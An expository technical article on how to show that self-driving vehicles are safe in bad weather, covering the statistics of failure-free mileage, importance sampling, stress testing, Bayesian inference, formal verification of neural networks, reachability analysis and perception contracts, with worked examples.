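Driving on real roads has no simulation gap, because the ice, spray and other drivers are real. But serious failures are so rare that a fleet can drive millions of miles without one and still have an unacceptable failure rate, especially in weather that makes up a tiny share of those miles.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of failing on every mile, whatever happened on the miles before. A failure can be any event the assessor cares about, such as a fatal crash. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is

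(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*pn*)

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Setting this probability to 5% gives *pn* = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the vehicle would have had less than a 5% chance of operating without a failure. Statisticians call 3/*n* the upper limit at 95% confidence. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*, because calculating that probability requires a prior belief about *p*.

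A fleet therefore needs about 300 million failure-free miles to support a limit of one failure per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the US research organisation RAND, uses the exact form *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence and *R* = 1 − *p*. Its target is the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which requires 275 million failure-free miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

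Showing that a failure rate is below a limit takes the fewest miles when there are no failures. One failure raises the requirement from 300 million miles to 474 million, and three raise it to 775 million. Measuring the rate itself takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

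When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) put the total at more than 220 million, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, nine times as many as the imagined 100-car fleet would. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive reported more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could drive this far before selling rides to the public, and Waymo did most of its driving while running a taxi service.

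Waymo's record also includes failures. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper limit on the crash rate of 2.9 per 100 million miles, against a human benchmark of 21. This is strong evidence about serious crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. It is weaker evidence about deaths alone, because 2.9 is well above Kalra and Paddock's target of 1.09.

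All these calculations assume that the vehicle stays the same. Waymo updated its software repeatedly while it accumulated those miles, and an update can raise or lower the failure rate.

### Splitting the record by weather

In April 2016, a member of a system-safety mailing list read a mileage requirement off RAND's graph. Thomas (2016) objected in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the claim holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers face.

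Dividing a record into parts quickly weakens the evidence for each part. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its data hub shows as a 100% reduction. But 3/*n* gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22 there. A fleet with the human crash rate would have had about a 15% chance of the same record.

The same division works for weather. Let *wᵢ* be the share of miles driven in condition *i* and *λᵢ* the failure rate within it. The overall rate is

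*λ* = Σ *wᵢλᵢ*

The table applies this to 300 million failure-free miles. The way the miles are divided among the rows is invented but plausible for a northern city. Each limit is calculated using only the miles in its row.

| Weather | Share of miles | Clean miles | Upper limit, failures per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 270 million | 1.1 |
| Rain | 9% | 27 million | 11 |
| Snow | 0.9% | 2.7 million | 111 |
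| Freezing rain | 0.1% | 300,000 | 1,000 |

The limit for freezing rain is a failure rate of one in 100,000 miles, a thousand times the overall target. To show that the car is as safe in freezing rain as the target requires overall, the fleet would need to drive 300 million miles in freezing rain without a failure, which means driving 300 billion miles in total. That total is a tenth of what all American drivers cover in a year, and at its present pace Waymo would take about 1,500 years to drive it.

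The rarity of freezing rain limits its effect on the overall failure rate, but it can still use up the whole budget. If freezing rain makes up 0.1% of miles and the car fails once per 100,000 miles in it, those failures alone contribute one per 100 million miles overall (0.001 × 0.00001), leaving no allowance for failures in the other 99.9% of miles. The overall rate also understates the risk on individual trips. A passenger travelling ten miles through freezing rain would face a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, whereas the overall target implies 1 in 10 million. If the company expands to a city where freezing rain makes up 1% of miles, the same car would exceed the budget tenfold.

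The limits in the table are also too optimistic, because miles in the same storm are not independent trials. Suppose the 300,000 miles came from ten storms. If each storm counts as one trial, ten storms without a failure show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of such storms would produce a failure.

An operator can split its record by weather only if it logged the weather along with the miles. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe sorting a log into "operational slices" such as urban driving by day on dry roads. They show that if a log records a safety monitor's failures without recording whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger, the data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

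### What a fleet learns about weather it avoids

Many operators pause service in severe weather. If a fleet never drives in freezing rain, then *n* is zero for that condition, and the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)⁰ = 1 for every value of *p*. The record would therefore be the same whether the cars could handle icy bends or would slide off every one.

The few miles the cars drive in freezing rain are a biased sample. They come mostly from the first minutes of a storm, before the cars have reached a safe place and before much ice has built up. If the company later lifts its restriction, the clean record is almost no evidence that the cars will drive safely through the rest of a storm.

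The record does support a claim about the cars and the stopping rule together. Suppose the rule keeps the fleet out of 99% of the freezing rain it would otherwise meet. Exposure then falls from 0.1% of miles to 0.001%, and by the formula, the failure rate in freezing rain that would use up the budget rises from one in 100,000 miles to one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free miles in freezing rain, which a company could drive on a closed course. Those miles would have to resemble the fleet's unexpected encounters with freezing rain, and the 99% figure would need separate evidence.

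### Importance sampling

Simulation can supply rare weather as often as engineers want it, and importance sampling corrects for the exaggeration. Let *p*(*x*) be the real-world probability of a scenario *x*, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test programme. Engineers draw *N* scenarios from *q*, record *I*(*x*) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and calculate

failure probability ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) · *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

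The ratio *p*/*q* reduces the weight of scenarios that the tests contain too often. Suppose freezing rain occurs in 0.1% of real one-mile drives, and a team simulates 10,000 such drives, half of them in freezing rain. The car fails in 20 of those 5,000 and in none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 20 × 0.002/10,000, or four failures per million miles. If the team had simulated weather at its natural frequency, it would have had about ten drives in freezing rain and a 96% chance of seeing no failures.

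Ding Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied the method in 2017 to crashes caused by drivers who cut in too closely. They fitted a model of lane changes to recordings from a large road trial, then skewed the model towards dangerous ones and reweighted the results. Their simulated car met as many challenging cut-ins in 1,000 miles as it would in 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. With the same speed-up, 300 billion miles would become 15 to 150 million simulated miles, a manageable amount of computing.

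This method also assumes that engineers know *p*. The Michigan team had recordings of many real lane changes, but nobody has a comparable record of how ice thickness, drop size and road grip vary together in freezing rain. If freezing rain makes up 0.3% of miles rather than 0.1%, the estimate above is too low by a factor of three. The tests must also include every kind of scenario in which the car can fail. If *q* never produces ice on the lidar window, the estimate omits the failures it causes, however the results are weighted. If the simulator misrepresents the weather, it gives a precise estimate of the failure rate in simulated weather, not in real weather.

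### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing gives up on the total failure rate and searches for the most probable way to make the system fail. At each moment of a simulated drive, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's change of pace. It earns a reward for causing a collision and pays a penalty for each improbable choice. It therefore seeks the sequence *x*₁ … *x*_T that maximises

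Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ), subject to the drive ending in a failure

Researchers developed the method for aircraft collision-avoidance software. In 2018, Koren and colleagues tried it on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing and compared two search algorithms. One explored a branching tree of possible disturbances, and the other trained a neural network to choose them. The network found collisions that were more likely to happen than those the tree search found, and it needed fewer simulator runs.

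Suppose the braking car hits a pedestrian if its detector misses eight images in a row, and that it misses each image independently with a probability of 0.2. The probability of eight misses is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000, so random simulation would need about 390,000 runs on average to produce one collision. Suppose the car also crashes if the road turns to ice just as it brakes, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A good search for the most probable failure would find the icy road, which is about 39 times as probable as the eight misses, and engineers would work on that first.

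But if ice on the camera caused the first miss, the next image will probably fail too. If each later miss has a probability of 0.95, the probability of all eight misses is 14%, and the icy road becomes by far the smaller problem. The ranking depends entirely on the model of the disturbances, which is mostly guesswork for ice and smoke. A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret, since the car may be safe or the search may have covered the wrong cases.

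### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, offers a way to estimate one from the other. Engineers choose a measure of danger, such as how much distance is left when the car stops, and set a threshold. For exceedances *y* beyond a high threshold, the theory predicts a particular family of curves:

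P(exceedance > *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* describes how widely the near misses spread, and the shape *ξ* describes how slowly they become rarer as they get more extreme. When *ξ* = 0, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/*σ*).

Suppose a car stops less than 2 metres from an obstacle once every 1,000 miles. A crash uses up all 2 metres, so *y* = 2. With *σ* = 0.25 metres and *ξ* = 0, the model predicts one crash in about 3 million miles. With *ξ* = 0.2, it predicts one in about 119,000 miles. With *ξ* = −0.2, the car can never go more than 1.25 metres past the threshold, so the model predicts no crashes. A few dozen near misses are too few to distinguish reliably between these three values of *ξ*.

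Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the approach on human drivers in 2006. They measured how narrowly vehicles on crossing paths missed each other at 12 junctions with traffic lights, predicted the number of right-angle collisions at each, and compared the predictions with crash records. At seven junctions, the prediction fell within the range that the records supported. The estimates were very uncertain because the observation periods were short.

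Seven out of 12 is encouraging for a method that used no crash data, but it is hardly enough for certification. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable when a driver brakes slightly late, but it fails when a car never detects the pedestrian, because the margin then does not shrink gradually from one encounter to the next. For example, even a hundred narrow stops on wet asphalt would not show how likely a crash is when the camera window has iced over.

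### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car goes on the road, its developers have test results, design reviews and perhaps a simple backup system that they have checked thoroughly. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the driving record, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that an assessor who invents this distribution adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when the record contains few or no failures.

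Their conservative version asks for less. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the car already meets an ambitious engineering goal *ε*, and the mathematics then finds the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement. For a clean record, this distribution places all the remaining doubt just above the required limit *p*, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Reaching a confidence of *c* then takes approximately

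*n* = ln[ *c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*) ] / (*p* − *ε*)

Zhao and colleagues used RAND's target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a goal a hundred times stricter. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, 69 million failure-free miles are enough to support the target, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, 476 million are needed. By the same formula, 95% prior confidence would require no test miles.

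The result therefore depends heavily on where *θ* comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a member of the group, defends this as more realistic than considering only mileage, but concedes that "strong claims remain hard to prove". After one death, the method also requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a common Bayesian method that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start.

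#### Carrying a record into a new climate

The same paper examines what a failure-free record in one city proves about another, and gives a difference in climate as one reason the failure rate might change. Suppose a fleet has driven 69 million miles without a failure in city A, enough to meet the target there with 90% prior confidence. The mileage it then needs in city B depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous than A.

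| Confidence that B is no more dangerous | Clean miles still needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, city B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, despite A's clean record, partly because the assessor's strong prior confidence applied only to A. A very long clean record in A also makes it more plausible that A is unusually easy, so beyond a certain point, more miles in A increase the number needed in B.

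If dry weather takes the place of city A and freezing rain that of city B, the guaranteed confidence in freezing rain is zero once confidence that it is no more dangerous than dry weather falls to 1 − *θ*, here 10%. This holds however far the fleet drives in either condition. Few engineers would give even a 10% chance that ice is no more dangerous than dry asphalt. An assessor could start from a weaker premise, such as that the failure rate on ice is at most 50 times the dry rate, but would then need evidence for the 50.

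### Conditions nobody has recorded

All these methods start from a list of conditions. In the 1940s and 1950s the statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much such a list leaves out. If *n* observations contain *f*₁ kinds that appeared exactly once, then

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁/*n*

*Forking* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the exact version, in which the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* + 1 observations, divided by *n* + 1, equals the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after *n* observations. This holds because the last observation is of a new kind exactly when its kind appears once in the whole set, and when the order is random, each observation is equally likely to be the last.

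Suppose an operator sorts 10,000 bad-weather trips by precipitation, temperature, wind, light and road surface, and 40 combinations occur exactly once. The chance that the next trip meets an unrecorded combination is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. Before a launch, the operator can use this estimate to judge whether more data collection is still turning up new conditions.

The estimate does not identify the missing conditions or show how the 0.4% divides among them. As *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* observes, the method assigns every unseen type the same frequency, so it treats a flash flood and an odd angle of evening light as equally likely. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen conditions are. They add 0.4% times their own failure rate to the overall rate, and their own rate could be anything from zero to certain failure. If every unseen condition caused a failure,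 the fleet could stay within one failure per 100 million miles only if it met new conditions no more than once per 100 million miles.

The answer also depends on how finely conditions are defined. If the operator sorts its trips only into rain, snow and freezing rain, no category occurs just once, so the estimate is zero. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the method to conditions with some data but too little. They first sorted 1,533 recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities. When they also divided the recordings by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 conditions, and the share of recordings in thinly covered conditions rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of recordings belonged to conditions with fewer than five examples. Nobody appears to have published the same calculation for driving weather, where the right level of detail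 is one that separates conditions in which the sensors or tyres behave differently.

Finally, the estimate assumes that observations are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. Trips through the same storm aren't independent, so a thousand trips through one blizzard make its conditions look well covered after a single event. The distribution also changes with the seasons and with expansion into new cities, so a small estimate from a summer log would not apply in January. If an operator parks its cars during storms, its logs lack storm driving all year, and the estimate would not apply to storms in any season.

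## Formal verification of neural networks and the systems they steer

Tests and driving records cover only the cases that somebody ran or encountered. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case in a stated set, including cases nobody has recorded. But engineers first have to describe the set precisely, which is difficult for bad weather.

### What a network verifier proves

A network verifier is a program that takes a trained network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a required property of the output. It tries to prove that

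for every *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has the property

The verifier may prove this, find a counterexample (an input in *X* for which the property fails) or run out of time.

A very small network is enough to show how the proof works. Its two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It has two hidden neurons and one output:

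*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = 20 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

A positive *y* means "clear road" and a negative *y* means "obstacle", because a large difference between neighbouring pixels suggests the edge of an object. Many real networks use the same function, max(0, *z*), in their neurons.

Suppose both pixels show dark asphalt with a brightness of 50. Engineers want to prove that the network still reports a clear road if noise changes each pixel by up to 8. Bound propagation calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time. Each pixel lies between 42 and 58, so the difference between them lies between −16 and 16. Each hidden neuron therefore lies between 0 and 16, and *y* lies between 20 − 16 − 16 = −12 and 20. Since this range includes negative values, the proof fails.

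The network is in fact safe from this noise. One hidden neuron is always zero when the other is positive, so they cannot both reach 16, but the separate ranges do not capture this. Complete methods account for it by splitting the problem into cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *h*₂ is zero, *h*₁ is at most 16, and *y* is at least 4. The opposite case gives the same bound with the neurons swapped, so the output is positive in both cases and the proof is complete.

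Given enough time, a complete method always proves or disproves the property. But each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion. The best tools avoid much of this splitting into cases by using sloping lines as bounds. Between −16 and 16, max(0, *z*) is never more than *z*/2 + 8. Applying this bound to both neurons and adding the results cancels the pixel differences, leaving *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ 16. This proves that *y* is at least 4 without splitting. In larger networks the lines are rarely exact, so the tools combine them with splitting and discard each case as soon as its bounds prove the property.

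### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare their verification tools at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Only eight teams entered the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the main track's 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

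The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 adjustable values to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, appeared in just 18 tasks, some of which let only a single pixel change. The task closest to a car's pedestrian detector used a version of the object detector YOLO with a much smaller network in place of its main part and images reduced to 52 by 52 pixels.

Verifiers can themselves contain bugs. The competition organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. In the main track, they counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them. A safety case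 could then cite a proof without relying on the tool that found it.

### Why a pixel bound does not describe snow

The small network's proof allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. Researchers often use this limit, written 8/255, to test a network's robustness to small disturbances. A snowflake in front of the asphalt might brighten one pixel from 50 to 220, a change of 170/255, or about 21 times the limit. The network's output would then be 20 − 170 = −150, a false obstacle. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to this image because the definition of *X* assumes that nothing, including weather, changes a pixel by more than 8 levels.

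Raising the bound to 170 would not help. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 120 and the road behind it 50. A bound of 35 already allows both to become 85, which erases the pedestrian from the image. No detector could find a pedestrian in that image, so the property is false for every detector at a bound far too small to include a snowflake. Real snow brightens some pixels a great deal and leaves others unchanged, while a pixel bound lets every pixel change in the most harmful direction.

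Training a network to be verifiable for a bound of even 8/255 greatly reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One trained for a bound of 2/255 classified 84% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% would stay correct under every change within that bound. For the same design trained for 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

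*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that engineers can express for neural networks among the field's current challenges. Researchers have responded by looking for smaller input sets that more closely resemble real conditions.

### Describing weather with a few numbers

Engineers can put a formula for the weather in front of the network and verify the two together. The smoke formula from earlier, *I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), gives a pixel's brightness when a share *t* of the object's light gets through. A photograph taken in clear air provides *J* for every pixel. If the smoke's brightness *A* is also fixed, the verifier has to search only a range of *t*, instead of thousands of pixel values that vary separately. The formula is linear in *t*, so engineers can add it to the network as a layer.

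Suppose the small network's two input pixels show the coat and the road, both 50 metres away. Smoke reduces the difference between them from 70 to 70*t*, so *y* = 20 − 70*t*. The network should report an obstacle, which requires a negative *y*. The output is negative for every *t* of at least 0.3, but at *t* = 0.25 it is 2.5 and the network misses the pedestrian. The extinction formula converts *t* = 0.3 at 50 metres to a visibility of about 160 metres. The engineers have proved that the network detects this pedestrian in this scene whenever visibility is at least 160 metres, which is the kind of limit an operational design domain (ODD) needs.

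This proof assumes that the weather follows the formula, which describes evenly spread smoke and a clean lens. Objects in a real image are also at different distances, so *t* varies between pixels and the verifier has to bound an exponential curve for each pixel.

Published sets with a physical meaning can be extremely narrow. One benchmark in the 2026 competition allows slight movements of an indoor robot's camera, including shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees.

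### veriFIRE: verifying an airborne wildfire detector

Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have applied the same idea to an industrial system that detects wildfires from the air. Their first paper, *veriFIRE* (2022), introduced the project. A 2026 paper by Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, also called *veriFIRE*, reports verification results. One network searches infrared images for suspicious spots. A second receives two successive 25-by-25-pixel crops of each spot and outputs a score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The team verified the second network, which has 92,481 adjustable values.

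The team built each test image by adding an artificial fire to a background recorded in flight:

image = background + *s* × fire pattern

The first property is that making the fire stronger should not lower the score. For every *s* from 1 to 2, the score must be at least as high as at *s* = 1. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 1,134 of 2,011 backgrounds and found counterexamples for the other 877, taking just under four minutes per background on average. A counterexample does not necessarily mean a missed fire, because a score can fall and still exceed the alarm threshold.

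The second property requires an alarm for every fire intensity in the operating range, every position of the fire within its pixel and every plausible amount of blur. A distant fire covers less than one pixel, but the sensor's optics spread its light over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the amount of blur varies between sensors. The manufacturer's blur formula was too complicated for the verifier, so the team trained a small network to approximate it and verified the two networks together.

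This was much harder, even though the set has only four dimensions. The verifier proved the property for 548 backgrounds, found counterexamples for 212 and reached the four-hour time limit on 1,251. Successful proofs took more than two hours on average. These results total 2,011 tasks, although the paper's description of the experiment mentions 1,698.

The 212 counterexamples are the more useful result. The team had used random testing to set the bottom of the intensity range at a level the network detected satisfactorily, but the verifier found fires within the range that the network would miss. Elbit's engineers now use counterexamples to identify the backgrounds that cause misses and to guide retraining.

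These proofs represent weather through the recorded backgrounds. Elbit collected the backgrounds in varied conditions, but each proof applies to only one and does not extend to clouds that look different. The fire's signal must also stay within the stated ranges. If haze weakens the signal, the proof still applies as long as the intensity remains above the minimum. But the blur range covers only differences between sensors, so water on the lens could spread the light further than the proof allows. The proofs also assume that the imitation network is accurate, which the team has tested but not yet verified.

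### Generative models in place of the camera

A generative network can learn from images how a snowy street looks, which nobody can describe with a simple formula. Engineers connect the generator's output to the network they want to check and verify the two together. The inputs are then a few numbers that control the scene, instead of all the pixels.

The 2026 competition included a network that generates images of the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The images are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the largest pair of networks has 68 million parameters.

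In another task, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. The verifier checks whether the steering commands stay within a margin of a linear rule. Engineers can then use that rule and its margin to study the aircraft's motion without processing images.

These proofs assume that the generator can produce every image the real camera might record, whatever the weather. If the generator was trained on images from clear days, it may be unable to produce snow on the taxiway from any input, in which case the proof would not cover snow. Research still has far to go. In a competition benchmark called "Real-world distribution shifts", for example, the generator produces slanted handwritten digits rather than weather.

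### Following the vehicle through time

When a car makes ten decisions a second, each one changes the input to the next, so engineers also have to verify this feedback loop. A closed-loop reachability tool starts with a set of possible initial states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It bounds the network's commands over that set, then uses the equations of motion to calculate every state the vehicle could reach by the next decision. It repeats this up to a chosen time. If none of the resulting sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe until that time.

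Each set is slightly too large because the tool must round outwards to be sure of including everything. The excess can accumulate until the set overlaps the unsafe region, even though the vehicle would never enter it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 tasks of this kind. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and their inputs were positions, speeds and similar quantities rather than camera images.

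In the cruise-control task, a car follows another at about 30 metres a second when the one in front slows suddenly. All four tools proved, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, that the follower keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. A quadrotor drone was harder to verify. CORA took 33 seconds to verify that it climbs to the right height and stays there, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with ranges of starting positions and speeds a hundred times narrower. No tool solved the spacecraft-docking task.

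How a controller is trained affects how hard it is to verify. For one navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds with a conventionally trained controller and about two seconds with a controller trained to tolerate uncertain inputs.

Weather enters these proofs through the equations of motion. The cruise-control model calculates the car's acceleration *a* from the commanded acceleration *a*_c and the speed *v*:

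rate of change of *a* = −2*a* + 2*a*_c − 0.0001*v*²

The last term is air resistance. The model has no term for road grip, so the car achieves almost any braking the network commands after a short lag. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a real car cannot brake harder than about 1 m/s². The drone's equations use a fixed mass of 1.4 kilograms and assume that the rotors deliver the commanded thrust, which ice on the propellers would prevent.

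Reachability tools can handle uncertainty in these equations if engineers specify a range for it. One competition task includes an unknown disturbance to a vehicle's acceleration, but its size is at most 0.0001, far too small to represent a gust of wind or a patch of ice.

### Perception contracts

The controllers in those tasks receive exact measurements, whereas a car has to estimate distances from camera images. A perception contract accounts for this difference by specifying, for each true state *x* of the vehicle and its surroundings, the set *M*(*x*) of readings that the perception system may return. For the braking car with an error bound of 2 metres, *M*(*x*) would contain every estimate within 2 metres of the true distance.

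*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a contract by two conditions. Let *h*(*x*, *e*) be the perception system's reading in environment *e*, *g* the controller, *f* the vehicle's motion over one time step, and *R* a set of safe states.

- Conformance: for every *x* in *R* and every *e* in *E*′, the reading *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: for every *x* in *R* and every reading in *M*(*x*), the controller's action takes the vehicle to another state in *R*.

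*R* is called an invariant set because a vehicle that starts inside it never leaves. *E*′ is the set of environments for which the contract is meant to hold.

The braking car shows how an error bound leads to safety. Suppose it makes a decision every *T* = 0.1 seconds, never speeds up, and can brake at *a* = 8 m/s² without delay. Let *R* contain every state in which the car still has room to stop, meaning that the distance *d* to the pedestrian is at least *v*²/(2*a*). The car brakes if its estimate *d̂* is at most *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *ε*, which at 50 km/h with a 2-metre error bound is 15.4 metres. The proof has four steps:

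1. By conformance, the estimate exceeds the true distance by at most *ε*.
2. If the car does not brake, *d̂* is greater than *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *ε*, so *d* is greater than *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*). The car covers *vT* before its next decision and still has more than *v*²/(2*a*) left, so it remains in *R*.
3. If the car brakes, its remaining distance and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so it again remains in *R*.
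4. The car therefore stays in *R* after every decision. It has room to stop in every state in *R*, so it never hits the pedestrian.

The first condition requires the 2-metre bound to hold in every listed kind of weather ("every *e* in *E*′"). The second depends on weather through the value of *a* in the vehicle's motion, which varies with the road surface.

Engineers can prove correctness on a computer because they know the controller and have equations for the motion. They can't prove conformance this way, because *h* includes the lens, the air and any precipitation. Researchers therefore check conformance against recorded data, or use statistics to choose a bound that holds with a stated probability. Miao and colleagues cite earlier contracts, built from data, for keeping a car in its lane, landing a drone and flying aircraft in formation.

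A contract also can't make up for a detector that misses the pedestrian. If fog can cause the detector to report "nothing ahead" when a pedestrian is 14 metres away, conformance requires *M* to include that reading. A controller that receives it will drive on, so correctness fails. The engineers would have to exclude the fog from *E*′, lower the car's speed or add another sensor.

### Correcting perception while driving

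Miao and colleagues also use contracts to correct a car's readings while it is driving. Because the car's true state is unknown, their method computes *M*⁻¹(*y*), the set of all states that could have produced a reading *y*. It then discards the states outside *R*, picks the riskiest of those that remain and controls the car as if it were in that state. For example, if the camera reports a vehicle 30 metres ahead, but readings of 30 metres sometimes occur when the true distance is 24, the method controls the car as if the distance were 24.

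The proof that this keeps the car safe relies on three assumptions. The true state must always be in the inferred set, which follows from conformance. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect. Any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. Weather affects the first assumption, which must hold for every environment in *E*′.

The team tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator with a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. A version of YOLO detected the vehicle ahead, and the network LaneNet detected the lane. Three road layouts, three controllers and six weather settings gave 54 scenarios. Five of the weather settings combined fog and rain at different strengths, and the sixth was clear.

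The car was safe in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception. With the learned perception, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction prevented 33 of those 45 failures. In these 33 scenarios, journeys took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car was not simply stopping whenever it was uncertain.

All 12 remaining failures occurred in scenarios where the true state was sometimes outside the inferred set, so conformance did not hold. The team had learned the inferred sets from 5,000 pairs of true states and readings, collected in three hours of simulated driving under 20 weather settings. In scenarios not used in training, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires 100%.

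The choice of controller made a large difference. Of the 15 foggy or rainy scenarios for each controller, nine remained unsafe with one, three with another and none with the third. Heavier weather did not always leave more failures, since the second most severe setting had one remaining failure and the third most severe had four.

These results do not show how often the method would succeed on real roads, because the team deliberately chose five weather settings in which perception failed, and the fog and rain were simulated. The car was safe in every scenario with perfect perception, so the experiment tested the effect of weather on perception but not the loss of grip that often comes with bad weather.

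### The case for conditional proofs

Defenders of a proof that depends on assumptions about the weather can argue that it replaces a vague question with specific ones, even if it may seem to leave the hardest question unanswered. Instead of asking whether the car is safe in fog, engineers can ask whether the distance error is below 2 metres in fog and whether the tyres can deliver 8 m/s², and they can investigate each question separately.

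| Proof | Weather assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel bound | No pixel changes by more than the bound | Compare images from a fixed camera before and during snowfall |
| Smoke formula | Smoke is even and the lens is clean | Photograph fixed targets beside a visibility meter |
| veriFIRE | The background and the fire's signal stay within the verified cases | Fly over controlled fires in haze and drizzle |
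| Generative model | The generator can reproduce what the camera records | Search for generator inputs that recreate real snow images |
| Cruise control | The tyres deliver the commanded braking | Compare commanded and measured deceleration on cold, wet roads |
| Perception contract | The error stays within *ε* and the grip supports *a* | Measure distance errors and braking during real storms |

The simulated driving experiment supports this defence. Because conformance was an explicit assumption of the proof, the team knew to check the logs of the 12 failures for violations of it, and found them in all 12.

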